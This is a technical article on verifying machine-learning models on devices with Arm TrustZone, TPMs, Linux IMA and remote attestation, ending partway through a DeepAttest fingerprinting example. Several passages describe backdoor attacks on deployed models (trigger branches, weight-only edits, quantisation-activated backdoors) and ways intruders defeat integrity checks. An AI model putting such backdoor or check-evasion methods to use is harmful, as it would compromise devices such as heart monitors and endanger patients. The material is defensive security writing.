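# Checking machine-learning models on devices with Arm TrustZone and trusted platform modules

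## What a reference digest proves, and the hardware that protects it

Phones, cameras, vehicles and medical sensors increasingly run machine-learning models on their own processors instead of sending data to a server. Once a model is installed, either as a file or as part of the device's built-in software, it sits on hardware that its developer does not control. To check that the model is still the approved one, the device can compute a digest, a short string of bits that depends on every bit of the model, and compare it with a stored value. Two hardware technologies can protect that comparison from intruders. Arm TrustZone divides a chip into a small protected part and an ordinary part. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a standardised security component, often a separate chip, that holds keys, records digests and signs reports of them.

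A swapped model can do harm while the device appears to work normally. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) gives electrocardiogram analysis as a case where the output of a model on a small device triggers medical intervention. If an intruder replaces the model in such a heart monitor with one that labels every rhythm normal, the sensor and display keep working but the alarm never sounds. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on models in phones, describes a similar attack on a system that recognises traffic signs. The attacker extracts the model, adds a hidden response to a chosen mark, puts the model back, and later places the mark on real signs.

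With a few lines of code, a program in the ordinary operating system can compute the model file's digest, compare it with the value in its settings, and load the model only if the two match. This check stops an intruder who can write only to the model file, but it is close to useless against one who controls the operating system. That intruder can overwrite the stored value with the digest of a replacement model, or patch the comparison so that it always succeeds. They can also tamper with file reading so that the checking code receives the approved file while the code that runs the model receives the replacement, or wait for the check to finish and change the model in memory. None of these attacks requires a weakness in the hash function.

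### Digests and signatures

A cryptographic hash function H takes an input of any length and returns a digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 32 bytes whether the input is a small keyword detector or a language model of several gigabytes. Flipping one bit of one weight changes about half the bits of the digest. For an approved model M, finding a different file M′ with H(M′) = H(M) by trial and error takes around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Finding any two files that share a digest takes far fewer, about 2¹²⁸, because each new attempt can match any earlier one, but both searches are impractical. The smaller figure applies if the supplier of the model is under suspicion, since a supplier could prepare a harmless and a harmful version together, looking for a pair with the same digest.

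The developer computes the reference digest, d = H(M), from the approved model M in advance. The device computes H(M′) for the file M′ it finds and accepts the file only if H(M′) = d.

A single fixed value suits a model that never changes. Most models get updates, and a digital signature is more convenient for those. The developer signs the digest of each new model with a private key and ships the signature with the file. The device holds the matching public key and uses it to confirm that the holder of the private key approved that digest. The device must then protect the public key, which stays the same between updates.

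Arm's guide to TrustZone on phone-class processors, *Learn the architecture* (2020), describes this arrangement for a firmware update, and the same steps work for a model. The ordinary operating system downloads the new image. Protected software then loads the developer's public key from flash memory outside the chip, hashes it, and compares the result with a hash that the manufacturer stored on the chip. If the hashes match, the software uses the key to verify the image's signature. It also compares the image's version with a counter that can only increase.

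Nothing in this chain is secret, and reading the reference digest, the public key or the hash of the key does not help an attacker forge a model. But an attacker who can change any of them can pass off any model as genuine, so the reference digest needs integrity. It also needs freshness, which the counter provides. Signatures do not expire by themselves, so last year's model still carries a valid one even if its developer has since found a serious flaw in it. Reinstalling such a version is called rollback, and a signature check alone does not detect it.

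*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for checking remote devices, recommends attention to the confidentiality of reference values, because these can give an attacker insight into the defences. It also notes that knowing a device runs a weak version of its firmware helps an attacker target it. But the check remains sound even if the digest is public.

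Keeping the model secret is a separate problem from checking that it is authentic. Vakulenko (2020), in *Using PSA Security Toolbox to protect ML on the edge*, uses signature verification for authenticity and encryption for secrecy. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 works and found that about a quarter of the attack papers dealt with theft of intellectual property, compared with half of the proposed defences. Much of the research on defences therefore concerns secrecy and has little bearing on whether a device is running the right model.

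### What a match shows

If H(M′) = d and d is genuine, the file the device hashed contains the same bytes as the file the developer approved. This does not show that the model performs well, because a model that misreads one electrocardiogram in ten also has a valid digest.

Backdoors are more troublesome. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) describes attacks that aim to make a model work normally on ordinary inputs but give the attacker's chosen answer on inputs that carry a trigger. Whether a digest check catches a backdoor depends on when it was inserted. DeepPayload, one of the attacks in the review by Huang and colleagues, takes a finished model apart, adds a branch that looks for the trigger, and recompiles it. Another attack, BARWM, alters only the weights, so a person inspecting the model has much less to notice. A digest check exposes both equally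 well because both change the model's bytes after approval. A backdoor inserted during training, before anyone computed the reference digest, passes the check every time.

Developers often quantise a model before putting it on a phone, rounding its weights to 8-bit integers so that it runs faster on small hardware. Huang and colleagues report an attack in which a backdoor is inactive in the full-precision model but becomes active in the quantised one. A clean test of the original is therefore weak evidence about the file on the phone, and the reference digest should be computed from the exact file that the testers examined.

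An attacker can also mislead an app without changing its model. In Smart App Attack, also described in the review by Huang and colleagues, the attackers found public models similar to those inside Android apps and used them to craft inputs that fooled 38 of 53 real apps. Each model's digest would still have matched. It would also match if an attacker inserted malicious code into the steps before the model, such as resizing or rotating an image. A digest of the model file does not cover that code, but a developer can create a separate digest for it.

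A match also doesn't tie any particular output to the model. Suppose the heart monitor proves to a clinic that the approved model is installed, then sends the message "rhythm normal". Malware on the monitor may have written the message without running the model. Kiri and colleagues state more generally that attestation, a signed report of a device's software state, certifies what is installed but doesn't guarantee what the device computes afterwards.

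### TrustZone, step by step

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that hardware isolates from the main operating system. On Arm chips, TrustZone provides this isolation by dividing the system into a normal world, which runs the ordinary operating system and its apps, and a secure world, which runs a much smaller body of software. The secure world's small size matters because everything in it belongs to the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. A bug in the secure world may endanger a reference digest stored there, while a bug in an ordinary app does not.

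On phone-class processors, TrustZone marks every memory access as belonging to one of two address spaces, secure or non-secure. Arm suggests thinking of this marker as an extra address bit. Software in the normal world can only produce non-secure addresses, so it cannot even refer to a secure location. Secure software can access both spaces. The interconnect, the on-chip network that joins processors to memory and peripherals, blocks non-secure accesses to secure targets. For large memories outside the chip, a dedicated controller splits the address range into secure and non-secure regions, and only secure software can move the boundaries.

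Peripherals follow the same rule, so a designer can reserve a sensor or a storage controller for the secure world. The rule must also cover other components that read and write memory, such as graphics processors and direct-memory-access controllers, which copy data without the main processor's help. Many of these components don't distinguish between the two worlds, so the chip's designer must either fix which address space they may use or put a filter between them and memory. This is easy to overlook in a machine-learning system, where a graphics processor or other accelerator may do most of the computation.

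Software can cross from the normal world into the secure world only at controlled points. On a phone-class chip, the operating system executes a special instruction, the secure monitor call, which passes control to a small piece of firmware at the highest privilege level. The firmware saves the state of the normal world, flips the bit that selects the world, and hands the request to a service, such as one that hashes a model and compares the result with the reference digest. Microcontrollers don't use this intermediate firmware. Normal-world code calls secure functions directly, but each function must begin with a secure gateway instruction, in memory that secure software has marked as callable from outside. A jump to any other secure address causes a fault. Arm (2016), in its guide to TrustZone for microcontrollers, explains that the marking is needed because a lookup table in secure memory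 might happen to contain the same bits as the gateway instruction and would otherwise be a valid entry point.

A hostile caller can still use the secure world's controlled entry points. On phone-class systems, the request travels through memory that the normal world can write, so secure code has to treat every part of it as possibly malicious. For example, if a hashing service writes its result to an address the caller chooses, a hostile caller could supply the address of the reference digest. The secure world would then overwrite the reference digest, which isn't secret but must not be altered, with the digest of the attacker's model. Microcontrollers have an instruction that lets secure code check whether a range of memory is entirely non-secure before accessing it.

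All of this depends on the right software setting up the boundaries, which secure boot is meant to guarantee. Arm processors with TrustZone start in the secure world. The first code they run is stored in read-only memory inside the chip, so nobody can rewrite it. It must be trusted without proof because no earlier code ran that could verify it. This code verifies the next stage before starting it, that stage verifies the secure-world software and the ordinary system, and so on.

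Secure boot can also check the model. Vakulenko notes that on small devices using TensorFlow Lite Micro, a software library for running models on microcontrollers, the model is compiled into the firmware, so one signature covers both. Larger devices may keep the model as a separate file. If that file comes from a different company and has its own update schedule, the device needs an additional key to verify it. Secure boot checks only at start-up, though, and a monitor or camera may then run for months without another check.

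The secure world must store its values between starts. *A survey on the (in)security of Trusted Execution Environments* (Muñoz, Rios and colleagues, 2023) describes secure storage as binding data to one TEE on one device. The data is often kept in ordinary flash memory, encrypted under a key that only the secure world can use. Encryption alone would suit a secret, but a reference digest needs protection against changes. In one example, Arm's guide accepts that malicious software can corrupt an encrypted file-system key, because corruption exposes no data. Corrupting a reference digest, however, attacks the check itself, so the secure world must be able to detect changes to the stored value, including its replacement with an older copy.

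The versions of TrustZone for phones (TrustZone-A) and for microcontrollers (TrustZone-M) share these ideas but differ in the machinery.

| | TrustZone-A | TrustZone-M |
|---|---|---|
| What selects the world | A control bit that only the highest-privilege firmware changes | The address of the running code |
| Way into the secure world | One monitor, through the secure monitor call | Many entry points, each with a gateway instruction |
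| Division of memory | Two physical address spaces | One memory map with secure, non-secure and callable regions |
| Saving state on a switch | Monitor software saves and restores the registers | Hardware saves and clears the registers when an ordinary interrupt breaks into secure code |

Phone-class chips and low-end microcontrollers both have little secure memory. Arm says a phone-class chip typically has a couple of hundred kilobytes on-chip, and Kiri and colleagues put the figure for a low-end microcontroller at tens of kilobytes. A 32-byte digest fits easily, and so does the hashing code, because it can process the model in small blocks. The model itself usually does not fit, so it stays in memory that the normal world can write to.

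A second problem is that on phone-class systems the ordinary operating system typically decides when the secure world runs. An intruder who controls that operating system cannot forge the result of a secure check, but can skip the check, or ignore its result and run the bad model. Arm's guide treats denial of service as tolerable, giving the example of a user who cannot play a protected film. A model check is effective only if something the intruder wants depends on passing it, such as a decryption key, control of a motor, or a signature that a remote server requires.

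### The trusted platform module and remote attestation

A TPM does less than a TEE. It runs a fixed set of commands and cannot run models or apps. It has three jobs here. It records measurements, which are digests of code or data, in registers that later software cannot freely overwrite. It stores small values and keys under access rules, some of which can depend on the recorded measurements. It also signs reports of what it has recorded. Muñoz and colleagues date the first version to 2003 and TPM 2.0 to 2012, and note that the cost of an extra chip kept TPMs out of most phones. Some devices instead use a firmware TPM, which implements the same functions in software inside a TEE. Both kinds rely on another component to supply the measurements, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. If that component hashes the good file but loads the bad one, the TPM will sign a report based on the good file's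 digest.

Signed reports let someone elsewhere judge the device, which is the purpose of remote attestation. Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), in *Remote Attestation*, a literature review, set out the usual exchange in four steps. The verifier, say the clinic's server, generates a random challenge and sends it to the heart monitor. The monitor computes a digest of the memory under examination, combines it with the challenge and returns the result. The server then judges the answer against the states it knows to be valid. With a signing key on the device, the reply has the form

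evidence = (c, h, Sign(k, c ‖ h)),

where c is the challenge, h the digest of the model, k the device's private attestation key, and ‖ means joining the two strings. The server confirms the signature, confirms that c is the challenge it just sent, and compares h with the reference digest.

The reference digest is now on the server, where an intruder on the monitor can't reach it. It still needs protection there. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify reference values at the verifier compromises the whole process. The device now holds an attestation key, which, unlike the digest, must stay secret because anyone who extracts it can sign false evidence from any computer.

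The challenge prevents replay, since without it an infected device could send a report saved before the infection. A matching challenge shows only that the device signed the evidence after the server sent the challenge, and the digest inside may be much older. If the monitor hashed its model at start-up at eight in the morning and the server sends the challenge at five in the afternoon, the signature is seconds old but the measurement is nine hours old. Birkholz and colleagues describe a remedy in which the device also reports the time between measuring and signing, though the server then has to trust the device to report it correctly.

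### Three attackers, and the gap between check and use

How much protection these arrangements give depends on the attacker, and three levels of attacker are enough to distinguish the cases. A *file attacker* can change stored files, including the model, but not the code that checks them. A *system attacker* controls the normal operating system and can read, write or run anything that the operating system can. A *physical attacker* holds the device and can probe its wiring, disturb its power supply or open its case.

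Birkholz and colleagues grade the protection of devices in nearly the same way. The lowest grade is isolation by the operating system, which restricts who can reach the keys; the middle grade is a TEE; the highest is specialised hardware that resists attacks that open the chip, disturb its power or clock signals, or exploit leaks through power use or radio emissions. A check in the ordinary operating system can withstand a file attacker if the reference digest is stored where that attacker cannot write. TrustZone is designed to protect against the system attacker, and its makers do not present it as a complete defence against the physical attacker. Arm's microcontroller guide leaves tamper resistance to the design of circuit boards and enclosures, and Microchip's *System Boot Sequence*, a page from a chip manual, cautions that TrustZone does not protect the processor from hardware attacks.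 Memory outside the chip is particularly vulnerable because an attacker with the right equipment can read or alter it, whichever world it belongs to.

Most published designs leave at least some physical attacks out of scope. Banks and colleagues found that attestation protocols generally disregard physical adversaries, on the grounds that a protocol cannot feasibly defend against them. Kiri and colleagues assume an attacker can copy the contents of flash memory, but they exclude fault injection, which deliberately causes hardware errors, and side channels, which leak secrets through signals such as timing and power use. A claim about "physical access" therefore needs to be read closely, because a design may assume that an attacker who has the device can carry out some physical attacks but not others.

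How far a physical attack spreads depends on what the attacker gets from it. Vakulenko observes that physical attacks are still hard to carry out on many devices at once, but that a secret taken from one device can enable a software attack on millions. A reference digest is public, so reading it reveals no secret, and overwriting it on one heart monitor doesn't affect the others. But if every unit shared an attestation key, extracting it from one would put them all at risk, which is why Arm recommends a unique key for each chip.

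At all three levels, someone can change the model after it is checked and before it is used. This interval is the check-to-use gap, and security researchers usually call exploiting it a time-of-check-to-time-of-use attack. Banks and colleagues count it among the most common attacks on attestation and describe two forms. In one, the compromised device keeps a clean copy of its code and presents that for checking while running something else. In the other, the attacker alters the code after it has moved from slow flash memory into working memory and before it runs. They name a fresh challenge as the usual countermeasure, but that only stops the device from sending an old answer and doesn't prevent a change just after an honest measurement. Birkholz and colleagues accept that such a race is always possible.

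Designers choose how long the gap lasts by choosing when to check the model. With a check at secure boot, the gap lasts until the next restart. With a check each time an app loads the model, it lasts as long as the model stays in memory. A check before every inference may shrink it to a fraction of a second, but requires hashing the whole model each time. Who can exploit the gap depends on where the model is kept during it. A file attacker has an opportunity if the program hashes the file and then reopens it to load it. A system attacker has one whenever the model is in normal-world memory. Moving the model into secure memory blocks the system attacker, but a physical attacker can still reach it if the secure region is in a memory chip outside the processor.

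## Model digests in a trusted platform module

Suppose a hospital ward has a small Linux computer that uses a model to analyse electrocardiograms from several bedside monitors. The model's developer tests and approves one exact file and computes its reference digest, and an administrator copies the file to the computer's disk. Every time the computer starts, it must confirm that the file still matches the digest before the analysis program loads it.

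A TPM can help check a model, but it receives only a 32-byte digest, which the main processor computes by hashing the model file. In *NV Indexes*, a chapter on the TPM's permanent memory, Arthur, Challener and Goldman suggest hashing even certificates outside the TPM because it is probably faster. For a model of several gigabytes, hashing outside the TPM is the only practical choice.

The TPM therefore depends on the hashing program to send the right digest, so earlier software must measure that program before starting it. On the ward computer, the firmware measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel hashes the model. As in secure boot, the designer has to trust the first piece of firmware without proof.

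### The extend rule

A TPM records measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software can only extend a PCR, which makes the TPM compute

PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ digest)

and keep the result. Let b, k and m be the digests of the bootloader, the kernel and the model file. The register starts at zero (32 zero bytes for SHA-256) and takes three values in turn:

P₁ = H(0 ‖ b)

P₂ = H(P₁ ‖ k)

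P₃ = H(P₂ ‖ m)

P₃ depends on all three digests and on their order. If the kernel's digest were added before the bootloader's, the second value would be H(H(0 ‖ k) ‖ b), which differs from P₂ because the hash function received different input. The order shows whether a driver started early enough to have interfered with the kernel's hashing of the model.

If the disk holds a tampered model with digest m\*, the kernel extends the register to H(P₂ ‖ m\*). To restore P₃, malware that starts later would have to find a value x for which H(H(P₂ ‖ m\*) ‖ x) = P₃, which takes around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Arthur and Challener's *Platform Configuration Registers* gives this one-way property as the reason that measurements can't be removed. Restarting the computer returns the register to zero, but the firmware then measures the bootloader again. PCs also have a couple of PCRs that software may reset at will,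 so a model's digest does not belong in those.

The bootloader records a tampered kernel's digest, k\*, before the kernel runs. The kernel can then send m while loading some other model, but the register will hold H(H(P₁ ‖ k\*) ‖ m) instead of P₃. However, if a system attacker exploits a bug in the approved kernel after start-up, no digest changes.

Even so, the record can expose software that secure boot lets through. Gorelik, Fadlon and colleagues (2026) note in *Peacock*, a study of attacks on PC firmware, that the BlackLotus malware got past Secure Boot with a vulnerable but validly signed bootloader. A PCR would record that bootloader's digest, so anyone checking the PCR could reject the bootloader.

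### Where the comparison runs

A PCR value has no effect until something compares it with a reference value. The ward computer's designer can put the comparison in ordinary software, in the TPM or on a remote server.

| Design | Where the comparison runs | What a mismatch does | What a system attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference digest in an NV index | Ordinary software on the main processor | The software refuses to load the model | Patch or skip the comparison |
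| Model key sealed to PCR values | Inside the TPM | The TPM withholds the key | Break in after an approved start, or run a different model that needs no key |
| Signed quote | On a remote server | The server withholds whatever it controls | Break in after the measurement, or refuse to answer |

An NV index is a small region of the TPM's permanent memory with its own access rules. Arthur and colleagues describe an administrator who stores a public key's digest in an NV index. Anyone can read the index, but writing to it requires the administrator's password. An administrator could store a model's digest the same way. The TPM can also block writes to an index until the next restart or permanently, and can limit an index to exactly one write.

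Someone with sufficient rights over the TPM can delete a locked index and create another under the same number. To detect this, the program that compares the digests can check the index's Name, which is a digest of its number, size, attributes and access policy. If the policy accepts writes only with the developer's signature, nobody else can produce a written index with that Name. These measures protect the reference digest from a file attacker. But a system attacker doesn't need to tamper with the index, because they control the operating system in which the comparing program runs.

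With sealing, the TPM itself makes the comparison. To seal a small secret, the TPM encrypts it with its own key and attaches a policy, such as a set of PCR values. It later decrypts the secret only if the policy is satisfied. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, protects its keys this way. For the ward computer, the developer encrypts the model with a key K, and the administrator has the TPM seal K to P₃. At start-up the kernel hashes the encrypted file, because it can't decrypt the model yet, then extends the PCR with the hash and requests K. If even one bit of the file or the kernel has changed, the TPM won't decrypt K.

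Withholding K keeps the approved model secret, but an intruder can still install a different, unencrypted model and alter the analysis program to load it. The designer can fix this by also sealing something the intruder needs, such as the key that authenticates the computer's messages to the nurses' station. Messages from the altered system would then fail authentication.

The TPM will also release K to any later program that can send it commands, as long as the PCRs still hold the right values. To prevent this, the loader can extend the PCR once more, with any value, immediately after obtaining K, so that the policy fails until the next restart. This does not protect copies of K or the model already in ordinary memory.

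A quote is the TPM's version of the signed evidence described earlier, and it covers selected PCR values and the verifier's challenge. Gorelik and colleagues explain how the verifier can check that a real TPM made the signature. Each TPM has an endorsement key with a certificate from its manufacturer. It can't sign quotes with that key, so it creates a separate attestation key, and the verifier must confirm that this key belongs to the certified TPM. In their basic protocol, the verifier encrypts a secret under the endorsement key and requires a quote that incorporates the secret.

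The server cannot recover m from P₃, so the computer also sends a log of the individual digests. The server repeats the extend calculation using the log. If the result matches the signed value, the log is complete and in order, and the server can compare each entry with its reference. The log needs no separate protection because any change to it would produce a result that does not match the signed value.

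Quotes usually carry RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, which a large quantum computer could forge. Milburn (2026) reports in *New TPM 2.0 specification aims to enhance security against quantum threats* that version 185 of the standard adds ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum attacks. This matters for equipment that a hospital expects to keep for fifteen years.

### Recording and enforcing in Linux

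The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can hash files as programs open them. Its two main functions, which *IMA and EVM Concepts* in the IMA documentation calls measurement and appraisal, are easy to confuse.

When IMA measures a file, it hashes the file, adds the digest to a log and extends a PCR, usually number 10. The first log entry is a hash of PCRs 0 to 9, which ties later entries to the firmware, bootloader and kernel that loaded earlier. Measurement never blocks access to a file, according to *Policy Syntax* in the IMA documentation. If the ward computer only measures its model, it will load a tampered one and log its digest, which is useful only if a separate verifier reads the log.

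With appraisal, IMA compares the file with a hash or signature stored beside it and, in enforcing mode, denies access if they don't match. Appraisal requires neither a TPM nor a remote verifier. Even in enforcing mode, a hash is unsuitable for a fixed model because IMA updates the stored hash after a program writes to the file. A file attacker who overwrites the model through the running system therefore gets a valid hash for the replacement. A signature avoids this because the developer keeps the private key elsewhere. The administrator must also write the rule to require a signature, since IMA otherwise accepts a plain hash too.

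Several other details matter for models:

- The default measurement policy covers programs and files that the root account reads. A model is data, so if an unprivileged service opens it, the administrator has to add a rule.
- IMA does not appraise file names. An intruder could rename an approved model for adult patients to take the place of the one for infants, and it would pass. The measurement log does include names, so a remote verifier could notice.
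- IMA checks a file when a program first accesses it. It does not detect later changes in memory, including changes to a file that a program has mapped into memory, which is a common way to load large models.
- A start-up option called "fix" makes the kernel correct wrong hashes instead of rejecting the files. Administrators use it to label files on a new machine. An intruder who can edit the start-up options could use it to approve a tampered model, unless the kernel was built to ignore the option.

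### Updates and rollback

When the developer releases a new model with digest m′, every reference to m becomes outdated. A remote verifier is the easiest to update. Its operator accepts both digests while computers install the new model, then deletes m. The administrator can overwrite m with m′ in an NV index unless the index is permanently locked. If the developer signs each model, the index can hold the digest of the public key instead and needs no change.

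Updating the model is harder with sealed keys, because the PCR will then hold H(P₂ ‖ m′) and the TPM will not release a key sealed to P₃. The administrator can calculate the new value in advance and reseal the key to it before restarting. A kernel update changes P₂, so the key must be resealed even if the model stays the same. Putting the model in a separate PCR makes the calculation simpler, but the policy must still include the kernel's PCR because the kernel hashes the model.

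TPM 2.0 also lets the administrator seal a key under a policy that names a public signing key instead of fixed PCR values. The holder of the private key then signs a statement of acceptable PCR values, and can sign another after each update without resealing the key. An Arch Linux manual page for the command-line tools shows the procedure. However, the master's thesis *Making TPM 2.0 extended authorization practical* describes TPM policies as difficult for practitioners to construct and debug, and a mistake can lock the ward out of its model.

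The TPM has counters that can only increase, which can be used to stop an intruder from restoring last year's model and its signed statement. Arthur and colleagues explain that a new counter starts from the highest value any counter on that TPM has reached, so deleting and recreating a counter doesn't reset it. A policy can include a condition on a counter's value. If the counter is at 7, the administrator can seal the old model's key with the condition that the counter is at most 7, and the new model's key with the condition that it is at most 8. Both keys work while the ward tests the new model. Once the administrator increases the counter to 8, the TPM will never release the old key again. If the administrator does this before the new model works, the ward will have no working model.

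### Where the reference comes from

A TPM protects whatever digest the administrator gives it, even if someone tampered with the model file before the administrator computed the digest. Labelling files already on a machine, as IMA's "fix" option does, carries this risk.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a proposed system for tracing a reference digest back through the model's training. At each stage, from data preparation to evaluation, software hashes every input and output. The work runs inside TEEs on server processors. Each stage ends with a signed record that includes the hash of the records for its inputs, so the records form a chain. A public log stores the records and reference digests in a hash tree that only allows additions. Anyone about to use the model checks the signatures and digests, then whether each stage ran as expected, then the chain as far back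 as their policy requires.

The Atlas prototype fine-tuned two language models, and the tracking added less than 8% to training time in preliminary tests. Atlas is designed to detect when a training service alters data or a download site serves a different model from the one the developer uploaded. It assumes that the log operator is honest and keeps accurate reference digests. It does not cover physical attacks or side channels, and Spoczynski and colleagues note that supporting attestation for graphics processors and other accelerators is still difficult. Users of Atlas therefore have to trust a log operator and a chain of hardware instead of one supplier's published digest, which is an improvement if the operator is independent of the supplier.

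AICert, described in Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, addresses the same problem by using a TPM to bind a model's weights to the code and data that produced them. A rented training machine starts from a fixed, publicly auditable software image, and its TPM records each software layer as it loads. AICert then downloads the base model and other inputs and extends their hashes into PCR 14. After training, it extends the hashes of the outputs into PCR 8. A quote over all these registers links the finished weights to their inputs, and a hospital could take the reference digest for its ward computer from the result.

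AICert's verification function automatically compares the PCRs for the software image with known values, but it has no known values for the PCRs that record the inputs and outputs, so users must check those by hand. A user who skips this step learns only that a known software image trained some model on some data. Mithril Security's description of the certificate as irrefutable proof of a model's provenance is therefore too strong.

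The hashes for most input files also use SHA-1, an older function. A dishonest data supplier could prepare two files with the same SHA-1 digest.

### TPMs made of software

*fTPM* (Raj, Saroiu and colleagues, 2016) describes the firmware TPM that Microsoft built for TrustZone's secure world. The firmware TPM shipped in millions of Windows phones and tablets, and unmodified operating systems and apps could use it.

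TrustZone isolates running code but, as Raj and colleagues point out, its specification does not provide the secure storage, persistent counter or source of randomness that a TPM needs. Microsoft required a flash controller with a replay-protected memory block so that an attacker could not restore an older copy of the TPM's encrypted state. The controller and the secure world share a key. Each write carries the current value of a write counter, so the controller rejects an old write that is resent. Each read request carries a fresh random number, which the controller includes in its authenticated reply, so the secure world can reject an old reply.

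The storage key comes from the formula

SSK = KDF(HF, DK, UUID),

where KDF is a one-way function for deriving keys, HF is a random number that the manufacturer burns into fuses on the chip, DK is a device key and UUID identifies the device. Both worlds can read DK, and an identifier is no secret, so the safety of the key depends on HF, which only the secure world can read.

For a short period during start-up, the TPM can't record anything, because the firmware has unloaded its storage driver and the operating system has not yet loaded one. But a TPM must record wrong password guesses permanently, or an attacker could restart the device after every few guesses to clear the count. Microsoft's design therefore sets a warning flag in storage before this period and clears it once storage is available again. If the device restarts and the flag is still set, the TPM treats the restart as an attack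 and locks itself, typically for several minutes. A power cut while the flag is set also triggers the lock.

Raj and colleagues compared firmware TPMs on four mobile devices with TPM chips in three machines. The slowest firmware TPM was 2.4 times as fast as the fastest chip at decryption and about 15 times as fast at sealing. This speed makes little difference when hashing a model, because the main processor computes the hash in either case.

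A TPM chip on the circuit board communicates over wires that an attacker can probe. A firmware TPM has no such wires, but it keeps its secrets in the device's main memory, which Raj and colleagues assume the attacker cannot read.

A firmware TPM also depends completely on its TEE. The PCRs, the attestation key and the code that enforces policies are all in the secure world. An attacker who can run code there can set the PCRs to any values, release sealed keys and copy the attestation key, then forge quotes on another computer. With a separate TPM chip, the same attacker could send false measurements from then on, but could not erase those already recorded or read the chip's keys. So a design that hashes the model in TrustZone and reports the result through a firmware TPM has only one barrier, because both steps depend on the secure world. The faulTPM attack has extracted a firmware TPM's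 secrets from AMD processors, which use a different TEE.

In *Securing Edge AI through trusted computing* (October 2026), the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that publishes the TPM standard, describes a demonstration with a firmware TPM from the company SecEdge. The device stores an AI application encrypted and locked to that device. Before the model runs, a trusted program in a secure enclave verifies the application, decrypts it and loads it into working memory. A thief who copies the flash memory gets nothing usable, and an attacker who can change files can't substitute another application. The group says this reduces the attack surface but reports no timings or tests against attackers. It also describes no check on the application once it is in working memory, so the gap between check and use lasts as long as the application runs.

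### When the check fails

A server that fails its check can simply stop, but it is less clear that the ward computer should. In *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, a talk for the security company DigiCert, Trzupek discusses a magnetic resonance scanner that obtains the key to its diagnostic model only after passing attestation. He argues that cutting off the model in response to tampering could be a safety hazard. He recommends enforcing the check at start-up and when releasing the key, repeating attestation between procedures, and defining a safe reduced mode for failures. In another of his slides, on protecting models in general, tampering takes the model offline instantly, and healthcare is among the intended markets, so a hospital would need to know which response a product uses before buying it.

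Loading a model that has failed its check is hard to defend. A model that labels every rhythm normal is worse than none, because the nurses believe their patients are being monitored. But most failures will probably have innocent causes, such as an unplanned-for kernel update, a worn-out flash chip or a firmware TPM that has locked itself after a power cut. Refusing to load any model that fails also lets an intruder interrupt care by changing just one byte of the file.

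The ward computer should therefore refuse to load the model and keep its other functions running. It can display the raw electrocardiogram, sound a simple alarm for very high or low heart rates, and tell the nurses plainly that automatic analysis has stopped. Those functions have to work without the sealed key, and the analysis program has to handle IMA's "permission denied" error without crashing and stopping the display.

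A scanner can safely repeat the check between patients, but a heart monitor may run for days without a pause. If a later check fails while the model is running, withholding the key has no immediate effect, because the decrypted model is already in memory. Someone has to decide in advance whether the software should then unload the model, and that decision is much easier if a second computer can take over the analysis.

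## DeepAttest: comparing a fingerprint in the weights inside a trusted environment

*DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) was the first published system for checking a neural network on the device that runs it. It checks whether the device's manufacturer authorised the network for that particular device, rather than whether the device holds one exact approved file. The team wanted to let a manufacturer sell hardware that runs only the models customers buy from that manufacturer. Their 2023 article, *Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design*, gives examples of the misuse they wanted to prevent, such as a customer loading a competitor's network or continuing to use the device after a licence expires.

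Because of this aim, DeepAttest's adversary may be the device's owner, who can experiment on the device for as long as they like. The hospital in the earlier examples, by contrast, wants its check to work.

DeepAttest also compares something other than a digest, in this case a short code called a fingerprint. The manufacturer writes the fingerprint into the network's weights, and the device reads it back inside a TEE. The technique comes from *DeepMarks* (Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar, 2018), which gave each customer's copy of a model its own code so that the owner could trace leaked copies. A tamper check, however, has to detect changes to the model, which a code for tracing leaks has to survive.

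### Marking a network

The manufacturer starts with a trained network and generates three secret tables of numbers:

- The codebook C has one column of 0s and 1s for each device. Column cⱼ is the code for device j, and v is the number of bits in it.
- The basis matrix U has v columns, u₁ to uᵥ, which are vectors at right angles to each other.
- The projection matrix X contains random numbers and turns a list of N numbers into a list of v numbers.

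To build a fingerprint, the manufacturer changes each 0 in the device's code to −1, multiplies each basis vector by the matching value in the code, and adds the results to get a vector f.

The manufacturer then chooses a layer to carry f. In a convolutional layer, which slides small filters over an image, DeepAttest averages the weights across all the filters and lists the averages in a vector w. For example, a layer with 128 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels and 64 input channels, has 73,728 weights but only 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 averages. Multiplying w by X reduces the 576 averages to v numbers.

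At first Xw has nothing to do with f. The manufacturer therefore trains the network a little further with the loss

L = L₀ + γ·MSE(f − Xw),

where L₀ is the network's usual training loss, MSE is the mean squared difference between f and Xw, and γ sets how strongly the training pulls the two together. This works because a large network has many settings of its weights that give similar accuracy, and some of them bring Xw close to f. Chen and colleagues set γ to 0.1 and trained for five passes through the data.

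Every device needs its own marked copy. The experiments used a codebook for 31 devices, so each network became 31 slightly different versions, each with its own digest. This is awkward for a medical developer who has tested and approved one exact file.

### Reading the fingerprint

The device keeps the code and the secret matrices in the TEE and the network in ordinary memory. A check pauses the network and copies the marked layer into the TEE. The TEE averages the weights to get w, computes Xw, and projects the result onto each basis vector. Each projection above a threshold (0.85 in the experiments) becomes a 1, and the rest become 0s. The network may run only if every bit matches the stored code.

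Chen and colleagues work through an example with seven devices. The code for device 1 is

c₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1),

so its fingerprint is

f₁ = −u₁ − u₂ + u₃ − u₄ + u₅ + u₆ + u₇.

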